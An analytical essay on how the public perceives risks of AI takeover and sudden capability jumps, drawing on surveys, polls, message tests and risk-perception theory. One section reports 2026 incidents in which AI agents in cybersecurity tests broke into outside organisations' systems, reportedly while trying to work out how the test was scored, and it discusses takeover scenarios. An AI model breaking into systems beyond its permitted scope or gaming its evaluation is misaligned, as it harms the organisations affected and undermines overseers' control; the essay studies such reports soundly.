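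Researchers sometimes place AI on the map without measuring where it belongs. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, call AI "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability". This is plausible, but it is a premise of their study, not a result. They sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their answers to a survey about AI. The most worried group, which they called "Extreme Alarm", made up 29 percent.

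People in the more worried groups also thought speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers were more serious problems where they lived. A high score for AI may therefore partly reflect a person's tendency to worry about most things, rather than anything special about AI.

### Ratings that come closer to takeover

The closest thing to a rating of AI takeover comes from a German survey. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rated statements about what AI might do within ten years. Each person saw a random 15 of the 71 statements, which ranged from "is humorous" to "destroys humanity". They rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it.

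The table gives average answers for some of the statements. The researchers rescaled the answers to run from −100 to +100.

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Personal risk: public | Personal risk: experts | Benefit: public | Benefit: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 | −24 | −33 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 | −29 | −76 |
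| considers humans as a threat | −12 | −47 | 39 | 23 | −30 | −61 |
| can optimize itself | 45 | 58 | 43 | 30 | 12 | 58 |
| learns faster than humans | 61 | 42 | 35 | 9 | 22 | 44 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 25 | 55 | 58 | 56 | −30 | −2 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 | −27 | −62 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 13 | 25 | 35 | 19 | −5 | 15 |

The public rated AI that humans can no longer control as the eighth riskiest of the 71 developments, and leaned towards thinking it would happen. When asked to choose the main priority for governing AI, 45 percent of respondents chose human control and supervision, according to *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which analyses the same public survey. The next most popular answer, transparency, got 13 percent.

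More strangely, the public ranked the destruction of humanity 28th for personal risk, well below AI that makes decisions about hiring. The expected-utility benchmark recommends discounting unlikely outcomes, but that doesn't seem to explain the ranking, because people thought it even less likely that AI would administer justice and rated that as far riskier (65). Across all 71 statements, the public's risk ratings had only a weak and statistically unreliable correlation (0.15) with their likelihood ratings.

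Many respondents may not have taken the statement literally. When asked how they would feel if AI did destroy humanity, members of the public answered −43 on average, which is less negative than their average for criminal misuse (−66). If everyone who took the statement literally chose −100 and everyone else answered at random, averaging zero, then 43 percent of the public and 81 percent of the experts would have taken it literally.

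These answers could reflect haste. The median member of the public finished the survey in 9.8 minutes. It asked five questions about each of fifteen statements, which left less than eight seconds for each of the 75 answers, even if the rest of the questionnaire took no time. The researchers say they captured quick emotional reactions more than careful judgements.

The expert figures have a different weakness, which is that only about 25 experts judged each statement (119 experts each judged 15 of the 71). Their answers varied so widely that an average could easily be wrong by 20 points. Even allowing for an error that large, experts and the public clearly differ on whether AI will destroy humanity within ten years, but they may not differ on how risky uncontrollable AI would be.

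### A scorecard

The German study measured likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value, but not dread, fatality or newness, so most scores for the two scenarios are inferred. In the table, "measured" means people have rated something close to the scenario, and "inferred" means the score comes from the definition, events, or how people responded to other hazards.

| Feature | AI takeover | Capability jump |
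|---|---|---|
| Lack of control | High (measured in part) | Fairly high, since the public has little say in it (inferred) |
| Fatality and catastrophic scale | High if it ends in extinction, otherwise unclear (inferred) | Low (inferred) |
| Novelty | High (inferred; measured only for generative AI) | High (inferred) |
| Difficulty of observing it | High in the early stages (inferred) | High (inferred) |
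| Precedent | Partial (inferred) | Strong (inferred) |
| Vivid image | Strong in films, weak on how it would really happen (inferred) | Weak (inferred) |
| Identifiable culprit | Fairly strong, if people blame the developer (inferred) | Weak, because there is no harm to blame anyone for (inferred) |
| Nearness in time | Mixed (measured in part) | High (measured in part) |
| Personal victims | None so far (inferred) | None (inferred) |
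| Available remedy | Disputed (inferred) | Moderate, since a developer can delay a release (inferred) |

AI takeover gets its highest scores on the features that define dread risk. Takeover by definition involves a lack of control. AI systems could in principle run human affairs without killing anyone, but many people who hear the word will probably imagine extinction. On these features alone, takeover should be about as frightening as nuclear war, but asteroid impacts have the same features and the Oregon students still ranked them below hurricanes.

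The absence of victims may matter less than it seems, because the evidence on identifiable victims has held up poorly. The lack of an agreed story of how a takeover would happen probably matters more. In one version, a single system seizes control of computer networks, while in another, people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. Asking people to picture a takeover could even make it seem less likely, as happened when people were asked to imagine the illness with obscure symptoms.

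How near AI takeover seems depends on how much of the scenario one includes. The German public leaned towards expecting uncontrollable AI within ten years but against expecting the destruction of humanity. They were more confident that AI would be able to optimise itself, which is one way a capability jump might begin.

Nobody seems to have asked people to rate a sudden jump in AI capability. The nearest statements in the German survey are "can optimize itself" and "learns faster than humans", which describe abilities rather than a sudden change. The public rated fast-learning AI as an average risk. They rated self-optimising AI almost exactly as risky as AI that destroys humanity, but this similarity probably has more to do with how they rated the destruction of humanity than with how they rated self-optimisation.

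### How much of a jump can an outsider see?

A jump in AI capability harms nobody by itself, so it leaves no damage to film. The evidence is usually a test score. One clear recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best AI model scored 0.5 percent when the foundation released the test in March 2026.

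The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that a new model from Anthropic scored 30.2 percent on 24 July. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September. The best score had risen about 125-fold in under six months and had doubled in the last six weeks. This was a jump in the best available model's performance on one kind of task, and it doesn't show that AI became 125 times more capable in general.

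Lay observers could have read about the scores but would have had trouble interpreting them. On the day that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software, it scored 99.9 percent with software that used features designed by OpenAI. Both numbers were correct, and the gap between them was larger than the whole rise from March to July. Readers might have taken the higher score to mean that machines had caught up with people, or dismissed it as a trick if they learned about the software.

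Using the model would not have helped much either. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations, so most people could not try it on the day of the score. Even when they could, few wanted help with unfamiliar puzzles. A chatbot that already writes decent letters of complaint cannot become 125 times better at writing them, so people who use AI for easy tasks may notice almost nothing when its performance on hard ones changes completely.

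People do notice AI mistakes. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, including one where a user asks for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of failures that begin earlier, when a company collects data or designs the system.

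If people judge the danger of AI by its visible mistakes, a capability jump could make them feel safer. A more capable model will usually make fewer obvious errors, so people would see fewer of the warning signs they recognise just as the model becomes able to do more harm. Li and colleagues did not test this, and a jump could also make some failures more visible, for instance if people trust the model with more important work.

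### Why steady growth can feel like a jump

Some apparent jumps are only steady growth that people failed to anticipate. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large something will become when it grows by the same proportion in each period. People often expect it to grow by the same amount instead.

Suppose that an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. Four months later, the system can complete two-hour tasks. An observer who has seen it gain one hour expects it to gain another hour every four months, and so predicts seven-hour tasks two years after the start. The correct answer is

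$$1\times 2^{24/4}=2^6=64\text{ hours}$$

The observer's prediction is about a ninth of the true figure. After one year, the prediction would have been four hours instead of eight, an error few people would notice. Half of the final 64 hours is added in the last four months, so an observer who checks only occasionally will think something dramatic has just happened, although the growth rate never changed.

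The bias also makes a low score look more reassuring than it should. Seven doublings take a test score from 0.5 to 64 percent, but after four of them the score is only 8 percent. Most people would call that a failure and would have little reason to expect three more doublings to take it past 50 percent.

This bias does not explain all the surprise about ARC-AGI-3. In March there was only one score, near zero, so there was no trend to misjudge. By late July there were two scores. Adding the same number of points each month would have given a forecast of about 40 percent for early September, which was much too low, while multiplying by the same factor each month would have given roughly 100 percent, which was much too high. Test scores cannot keep doubling because they stop at 100, so even someone who understands exponential growth perfectly would have had trouble predicting the September score.

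A homeowner can look up how often a river has flooded, but the record of capability jumps is short, and a past jump on a puzzle test is weak evidence about when the next one will come or which abilities it will involve. Jumps rate high on precedent in the scorecard because they have clearly happened. But none has been a disaster, so remembering one gives people no particular reason to fear the next.

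### Do the incidents of 2026 supply a precedent?

According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, an August report by the AI evaluation group METR, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The report found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

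These events resemble parts of a takeover. The agents entered systems without permission, and in the Hugging Face case large numbers of them worked together. The victims were real organisations outside the companies running the tests. Sceptics can no longer say, as they could before 2026, that nothing of the kind has ever happened outside a laboratory or a film.

The agents did not gain lasting control of anything, and lasting control is the most important part of a takeover. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. The incidents are therefore a precedent for AI agents escaping the limits people set for them, but not for AI agents ruling anyone. A person could accept every detail of the reports and still think takeover is very unlikely.

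How much these incidents should change someone's mind depends on what that person believed before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 10 percent chance that developers cannot reliably contain their agents, and thinks incidents like these are four times as likely if that is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, and the probability from 10 to about 31 percent. If takeover requires this failure and has a 1-in-20 chance of following from it, the probability of takeover roughly triples, from 0.5 to about 1.5 percent, but is still small. Someone who calls the incidents a serious warning and someone who says that takeover remains improbable could both be reasoning correctly.

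The incidents do not create vivid images. Nobody died, and a break-in by software offers nothing to see except perhaps text on a screen. Three Mile Island did not kill anyone immediately either, but people could connect it with the atomic bomb. The break-ins would alarm people in the same way only if people connected them with a disaster they can already picture.

People may also forget the break-ins, much as demand for insurance fades after a flood. The break-ins directly affected only a few organisations, so people could forget them even faster unless similar incidents keep happening.

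### Fiction, everyday use and benefits

Films already provide a picture of AI disaster. In the *Terminator* films, a military system called Skynet attacks humanity with nuclear weapons and then with robots. Almost anyone can describe that story, which should make AI takeover easier to imagine than asteroid impacts were for the Oregon students.

But a story that everyone knows is fictional can make the real danger seem fictional too. Somebody who pictures takeover as an army of metal skeletons may dismiss the idea on learning that robots still have trouble climbing stairs. They may also fail to recognise a takeover that doesn't involve robots. Respondents in a University of Zurich study clearly distinguished abstract scenarios from specific, tangible problems with AI, and took the specific problems particularly seriously. Fiction probably does more to make takeover easy to picture than to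 make people believe in it or demand action.

Everyday use should lower AI's novelty scores. Nuclear power became less unknown between 1978 and 2013, and far more people have used a chatbot than have visited a reactor. But in April 2025 the Italian workers still rated generative AI as the least familiar of the seven digital hazards, although they all used digital tools at work.

Familiarity with AI can also go with either higher or lower perceived risk. Li and colleagues describe a study of ChatGPT in which people who knew more about it thought it riskier, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. In the German survey, people who felt better prepared to use AI thought it slightly less risky. The correlation was −0.18, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in perceived risk.

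Years of harmless use may affect how people feel about AI, but they are poor evidence about the risk of takeover. If a million households live near different rivers and none of them floods, that is good evidence that floods are rare, because each river could have flooded separately. People who use the same chatbot safely do learn about its ordinary risks, such as bad advice. But a takeover would affect all of them at once, so even a million users' experiences show little more than that it has not happened yet.

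Perceived benefits are likely to lower the scores further. In the German survey, members of the public who saw AI as more useful also tended to see it as less risky (a correlation of −0.64). Across the 71 statements, those rated more useful also tended to be rated less risky (−0.52), but that figure depends on which statements the researchers chose. A list that includes both "improves our health" and "is misused by criminals" will produce some of this pattern simply because of what it includes. When the researchers used perceived risk and benefit together to predict how positively each person viewed AI overall, benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for experts.

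This should affect capability jumps more than takeover. Hardly anyone would call a takeover useful, but a jump would appeal to anyone who wants a better doctor, tutor or programmer. The German experts gave self-optimising AI a benefit score of 58 and an overall rating of 29. The public rated it slightly negatively overall, at −10, but also thought it more useful than not. Unlike a flood, a capability jump may give people a better product straight away, while any harm it leads to comes later and is harder to trace back to it.

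## How has the public responded to warnings of AI catastrophe?

People can agree that AI might destroy humanity without thinking it likely. They can also think it likely but seldom worry about it, or worry about it but do nothing. Pollsters rarely ask the same people about possibility, likelihood, worry and action, so "most Americans fear AI" and "hardly anyone cares about AI" can both be fair summaries of public opinion.

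### From possible to important

The vaguest poll questions about AI risk get the most agreement. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September 2026, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults were concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 could easily agree with that.

Earlier that month, Politico asked people how great they thought the risk was that AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the result, but the majority in its headline includes people who called the risk only moderate. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the full breakdown. An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked whether there was a high risk of human extinction,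 according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey for the magazine The Argument in which voters also named their most important issues.

| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September | US adults | Very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
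| Politico, 13–15 September (The Blaze) | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Same poll | Same | A significant risk (20%) or almost certain (17%) | 37% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October (The Pulse of NH) | US adults | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June (Jain) | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
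| Same poll | Same | AI is one of my two top issues | 6% |

The Argument's survey is the most informative because the publication asked the same voters about both the likelihood of extinction and the importance of AI as an issue. Twenty-five percent thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. About 2 percent of all voters thought extinction was likely and did rank AI as a top issue, which is roughly 7 percent of those who expect extinction. Among everyone else, about 5 percent ranked AI as a top issue, and the difference could be due to rounding. Voters who say AI will probably end humanity seem no more likely than other voters to treat it as a priority.

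Perhaps they don't quite mean it, as many Germans apparently did not when they rated AI that "destroys humanity". The question, as Jain reports it, gave no date, so they may also expect extinction in the distant future, while voters' top issues are usually about the present. In a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. The two surveys differ too much to compare directly, but AI may rank higher when people think about the future.

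People seldom bring up AI unless asked about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries. Without prompting, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Internet searches for "AI extinction" also stayed extremely low, even after hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a public warning in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the news media were widely reporting suicides linked to chatbots.

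People who worry about AI worry more about other people using it to do harm than about AI acting on its own. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order of concern among 2,051 adults surveyed from 16 to 18 September, though most of them worried about both. In YouGov's British interviews, 32 percent of people brought up misuse such as fraud, scams and deepfakes. Scammers are identifiable culprits with an obvious motive, and most people have already encountered one.

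### Did the incidents of 2026 change opinion?

Few pollsters asked the same questions before and after the AI break-ins of July 2026 and the warnings from AI companies in September, so it is hard to use them to test whether real events change opinion. Our World in Data points out that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare.

The most direct comparison comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53 percent expected more harm, and the pollsters said this had changed little since March. But someone could have become much more worried about extinction over the summer and still given the same answer about daily life.

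A second series, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, is about catastrophe but has a less useful starting point, 2023. Between then and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov had already reported an increase in overall concern between March 2025 and later that year, so at least some of the rise came before the incidents.

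Both groups could read about the same break-ins, so the events alone do not explain why only liberals became more concerned. People may be taking their cues from politicians and commentators they trust. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and in October only 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40 percent of Democrats, according to The Pulse of NH. This could be an informational cascade of the kind that Kuran and Sunstein describe, but with a separate cascade in each party. (The parties are not always so far apart. In Politico's poll, 17 percent of voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.)

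Comparing polls that asked different questions is not a reliable way to fill the gaps. In a survey that YouGov published by March 2026, 41 percent of Americans were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. This figure is not comparable with the 73 percent in September, because the March question did not name AI and asked whether a technology *will* end the human race, not whether it could threaten it. The rise in the table from 27 percent in June to 33 percent in October also comes from different questions.

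In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* both reported growing worry. The warnings were still in the news at the time, and the worry may not last. Repeating an existing survey would be the best way to find out. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), for example, put its core questions about AI to about 1,300 adults in February and March and to a similar number in June and July.

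If people learned something from the break-ins, the lesson may have been limited to hacking, which is what the agents had done. In the October poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, 40 points more than saw a high risk of extinction.

### What frightening headlines change

Critics of extinction warnings have long worried that the warnings distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times. Participants read five items about either AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control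 group read nothing.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating on a five-point scale rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about a quarter of the participants moving up one step. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

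The same headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which is further evidence against the idea that people have a finite pool of worry. Present harms remained the bigger concern in every group.

The capability rating is hard to interpret because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A person who thinks a disaster is possible but very unlikely could give a high or a low likelihood. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and began asking separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third experiment, people thought catastrophes were less likely than present harms but rated the impact of both about the same.

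The second result is odd because, if people focus on how bad an outcome is, as Sunstein's account of probability neglect suggests, a threat to humanity's survival should stand out on this question. The result may be another sign that most people do not think of extinction as uniquely bad. But participants also rated the impact of AI's benefits similarly, so they may have taken "significant" to mean important, whether good or bad.

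The experiments provide little evidence about whether warnings lead people to act. Hoes and Gilardi gave some participants the chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they discuss only the ratings in their short article.

### Which warnings people find compelling

Campaigners want to know which warnings would get people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

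Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second-lowest in most demographic groups. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, where they came fourth.

These scores are purely relative. Someone who finds all four messages alarming still has to choose one as the least compelling, so a message can come last even if it works. A high score also does not show that a message leads to action. The researchers present the test as a way to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but nobody had to do either. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they felt it was up to them to retrain.

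Three messages are too few to represent a theme. One message about AI as a therapist lowered the mental-health theme's overall score, while people picked the other two as best about as often as worst. One unappealing message could have done the same to the existential-risk theme. Consistent results across age groups do not rule this out, because every group read the same messages.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they openly say they want to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI. They argue in their paper, before reporting the test, that extinction warnings do not work, so they had a reason to welcome the result. But they also take the risk of extinction seriously and would presumably have been happy to learn that warning people about it works.

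They suggest, while acknowledging that they have no direct evidence of this for AI, that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate an AI takeover to anything in their own lives. The first suggestion looks the weakest. They note that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion although it was about mass death. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. But that would make the lack of a precedent the main obstacle for AI, rather than the mention of death.

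### An evening at Harvard

A longer, more personal argument may persuade people when headlines do not. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, and from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

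Respondents chose from seven ranges to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, a move of only one range, from 40–60 percent to the next one up. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but ten people are too few to support any conclusion.

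People who attend a talk on a book with that title don't represent the general public, and half of the attendees are missing from the comparison. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of his arguments from any wish to please him or from the effect of answering the same questions twice. Attendees also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which probably raised everyone's estimates. There was no follow-up a month later, so the change may not have lasted.

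Before the event, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only 57 percent put the risk at 40 percent or higher. So at least 36 percent of the sample called it a priority while putting the risk below 40 percent. They may have multiplied a smaller chance by an enormous loss, as expected-utility theory recommends, or ignored the chance altogether, and one survey question is not enough to tell which.

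### Does likelihood affect what people think of AI?

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a German survey of 71 statements about AI, found that the perceived risk and benefit of a development together accounted for about 96 percent of the variation in how positively the public viewed it. The development's likelihood had a correlation of only 0.05 with that view, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This resembles probability neglect but may not be an example of it.

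The wording of the question undermines this interpretation. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) gives the full question, which is whether people would consider a development positive or negative "should it come true". That covers only how good or bad the outcome would be if it happened, so a perfectly consistent person would ignore its likelihood when answering. A house fire would be just as bad for the owner whether its chance was 1 in 200 or 1 in 2,000.

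Ratings of personal risk were also only weakly related to likelihood, even though the question about personal risk has no such condition and most people would say that a more likely harm is a greater risk.

Even this does not show probability neglect, because the developments differ in severity as well as likelihood. Suppose that three of them have chances of 10, 30 and 60 percent and would do 60, 20 and 10 units of harm, respectively. Multiplying chance by harm gives 6 each time. Somebody who takes full account of likelihood would call all three equally risky, and a researcher would find no link between likelihood and perceived risk. The German list has some of this pattern, since people thought it very likely that AI would drive cars and unlikely that it would destroy humanity.

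The results for individuals weakly suggest that likelihood does matter. People who gave the developments they saw higher average ratings for likelihood also tended to rate them as riskier, with a correlation of 0.21. But some people may choose high numbers on every scale, which would produce the same result.

### The missing experiment

Hoes and Gilardi came closest to testing whether people neglect the probability of an AI catastrophe, but they varied the subject of the headlines, not the probability. A direct test would have to tell people different probabilities and compare their responses, which none of the studies above did. Such an experiment may not exist yet, though it would not be hard to run.

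Participants could read that a panel of forecasters puts the chance of a catastrophe that kills most people within 30 years at either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. Half would read that the cause is AI and half that it is an asteroid, with the same number of deaths in both cases. Each person would see only one version. Everyone would then receive a bonus of, say, $10 and decide how much of it to give to a group working to prevent that catastrophe.

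The asteroid serves the same purpose as radon did in the nuclear waste study. If making the catastrophe ten times more likely increases donations much less for AI than for the asteroid, something about AI makes people less sensitive to probability. To attribute this to fear, the researchers would also need to check that people find the AI version more frightening.

The researchers would need far more people than the 83 law students in Sunstein's arsenic experiment. Suppose that the tenfold rise triples the typical donation for the asteroid but only doubles it for AI, and that donations commonly range from a quarter of the typical amount to four times that amount. The researchers would then need about 360 donors in each of the four groups, or roughly 1,450 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than three times as many people for their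 last experiment.

After deciding on a donation, participants should say how likely they themselves think the catastrophe is. Otherwise, as in the nuclear waste study, disbelief could be mistaken for probability neglect. Half of each group should also read that their donation would pay for something with a good chance of reducing the danger. The table shows what the main explanations predict.

| Explanation | What happens when the stated chance of an AI catastrophe rises tenfold |
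|---|---|
| Probability neglect | People believe the higher figure but give hardly any more |
| Low dread | People give little at the lower chance but clearly more at the higher one |
| Probability threshold | Many people give nothing at the lower chance, and far fewer give nothing at the higher one |
| Disbelief | People's own estimates barely change, so their donations barely change |
| Nothing useful to do | Donations rise only if they would pay for something that works |

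Researchers could detect neglect with two probabilities, but to locate a threshold they would need five or six groups, with probabilities ranging from perhaps 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They would look for a point at which the share of people giving nothing suddenly drops.

### Which explanation fits best?

The simplest explanation for why most people pay little attention to warnings of AI catastrophe is that they don't believe them. About two-thirds of Americans do not say that AI poses a high or significant risk of destroying humanity. Whether or not they are right, their view doesn't require an unusual attitude to probability.

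It cannot explain the quarter of voters who call extinction likely and rank other issues higher, at least if they mean what they say. A probability threshold cannot explain them either, because nobody would treat a likely event as impossible. A threshold might apply to people who think the chance is small, but these polls offered words such as "moderate" and "likely" instead of numbers, and "low risk" might mean 1 in 10 to one person and 1 in a million to another.

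Some evidence suggests that the public feels little dread. Existential risk was the least compelling theme in the message test. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans in the spring how they felt about advances in AI, 54 percent chose "cautious" and 47 percent "concerned", both fairly mild words. But in September, 38 percent of adults were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. People evidently can feel strongly about this risk when a pollster raises it, even if they rarely think of it otherwise.

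Feeling powerless is probably another reason people rank AI low among their concerns. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* cites a British study in which people felt they had little power over AI's development, which they thought governments and companies controlled. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people saw AI as something that happens to them. But powerlessness cannot be the whole reason, because an ordinary person can do just as little about war or climate change, and the people in their survey ranked both as more important than AI.

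Unlike an AI catastrophe, war and climate change already do damage that people can see. That suggests the voters who expect extinction but rank AI low are thinking of something vague and far off, or are agreeing with a dramatic statement when doing so has no consequences for them. Pollsters could check this by asking the people who call extinction likely when they expect it and what odds they give it.

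## Is it a mistake to let dread outweigh probability?

Experiments can show that frightened people respond weakly to probability, but not that this is a mistake. Sunstein argues that it usually is. He claims that equally bad outcomes deserve different responses if their chances differ greatly, so it isn't fully rational to treat a 1 percent chance of something as nearly equivalent to a 99 percent chance, or even a 10 percent chance. He adds that people feeling strong emotion come close to doing this. Elected officials respond to public demands, so their laws will tend to have the same fault. He concludes that policy needs some protection from public fear.

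One of his examples is the American "summer of the shark" in 2001. In the month to 4 September he found 940 references to shark attacks in a news database, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. New regulations followed. In 1996 sharks had injured or killed 18 people in the United States, while buckets and pails had injured or killed more than 10,000. (The comparison flatters sharks, since far more people handle buckets than swim near sharks, and most bucket injuries are presumably minor.)

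The protection Sunstein proposes includes cost-benefit analysis, specialists who review proposed laws, and legislatures that leave more decisions to expert agencies. Courts already provide some of it. In 1980 the Supreme Court required the federal workplace safety agency to show that a risk was significant before regulating it. The justices suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer would be too small, while one in a thousand might well be enough. A lower court later rejected a ban on asbestos products partly because, by the government's own figures, the ban on shingles would cost $72 million to $106 million for each life saved.

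### Values that death counts leave out

Paul Slovic thinks that ordinary people have a rationality of their own, because they care about things experts' death counts leave out, such as fairness and control. Sunstein agrees that governments should be particularly concerned about risks that fall mainly on the poor, and that people reasonably care about deaths involving special suffering. But he thinks the public worries more than experts about sharks, terrorism and nuclear power in large part because people neglect probability.

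Slovic's values can justify spending more on a dreaded hazard, but not spending the same amount whatever its probability. If a slow death from cancer is three times as bad as a sudden one, it is worth paying three times as much to avoid any given chance of it. A tenfold rise in that chance should still raise the payment nearly tenfold. The dreadfulness of electric shocks therefore can't justify paying only a little more to avoid a nearly certain shock than a very unlikely one.

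Sunstein's argument is weaker when he uses probability neglect to explain real disputes. The dispute about nuclear power, for example, was partly about how many people an accident could kill, and laypeople may have given their own estimates full weight. The experiments also suggest that fear usually reduces people's response to probability without removing it. That is a reason to check the public's priorities against the numbers, but it does little to justify assuming that frightened people ignore probability.

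### Emotion as a judgement about values

Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, goes further than Slovic by rejecting the assumption that people who take a position on a dangerous activity are weighing its costs and benefits, whether well or badly. He argues that they are often judging what it would mean for society to tolerate or forbid the activity, and that their emotions help them perceive which position fits their values. He borrows from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who treats emotions as judgements of value. On her account, someone who felt no grief when a person they valued died would be failing to grasp something about their loss.

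This gives Kahan another explanation for probability neglect. He cites a survey in which 87 percent of people who opposed more gun control agreed that it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection, even if gun control greatly reduced crime. The chance of being shot has little bearing on that objection, so it would be odd to call it a miscalculation.

Kahan says that studies of probability neglect fit both his theory and Sunstein's, but some of them seem to fit Sunstein's better. The Basel students gave the odds less weight when choosing between drugs than in choices about money, even though they chose the drugs privately and no law or social group was at stake. Kahan's theory is more plausible for nuclear waste, where people may object to the company responsible as much as to the radiation.

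Emotion can also fit a person's values and still distort their view of the facts. Ware, in *Emotions in the Evaluation of Legal Risk*, describes an experiment by Bright and Goodman-Delahunty in which some mock jurors saw photographs of a murder victim's wounds. Compared with jurors who saw no photographs, they were angrier with the defendant, were more likely to convict, and judged the prosecution's evidence to be stronger. Anger is a fitting response to a murder, but photographs of wounds are usually poor evidence of who inflicted them.

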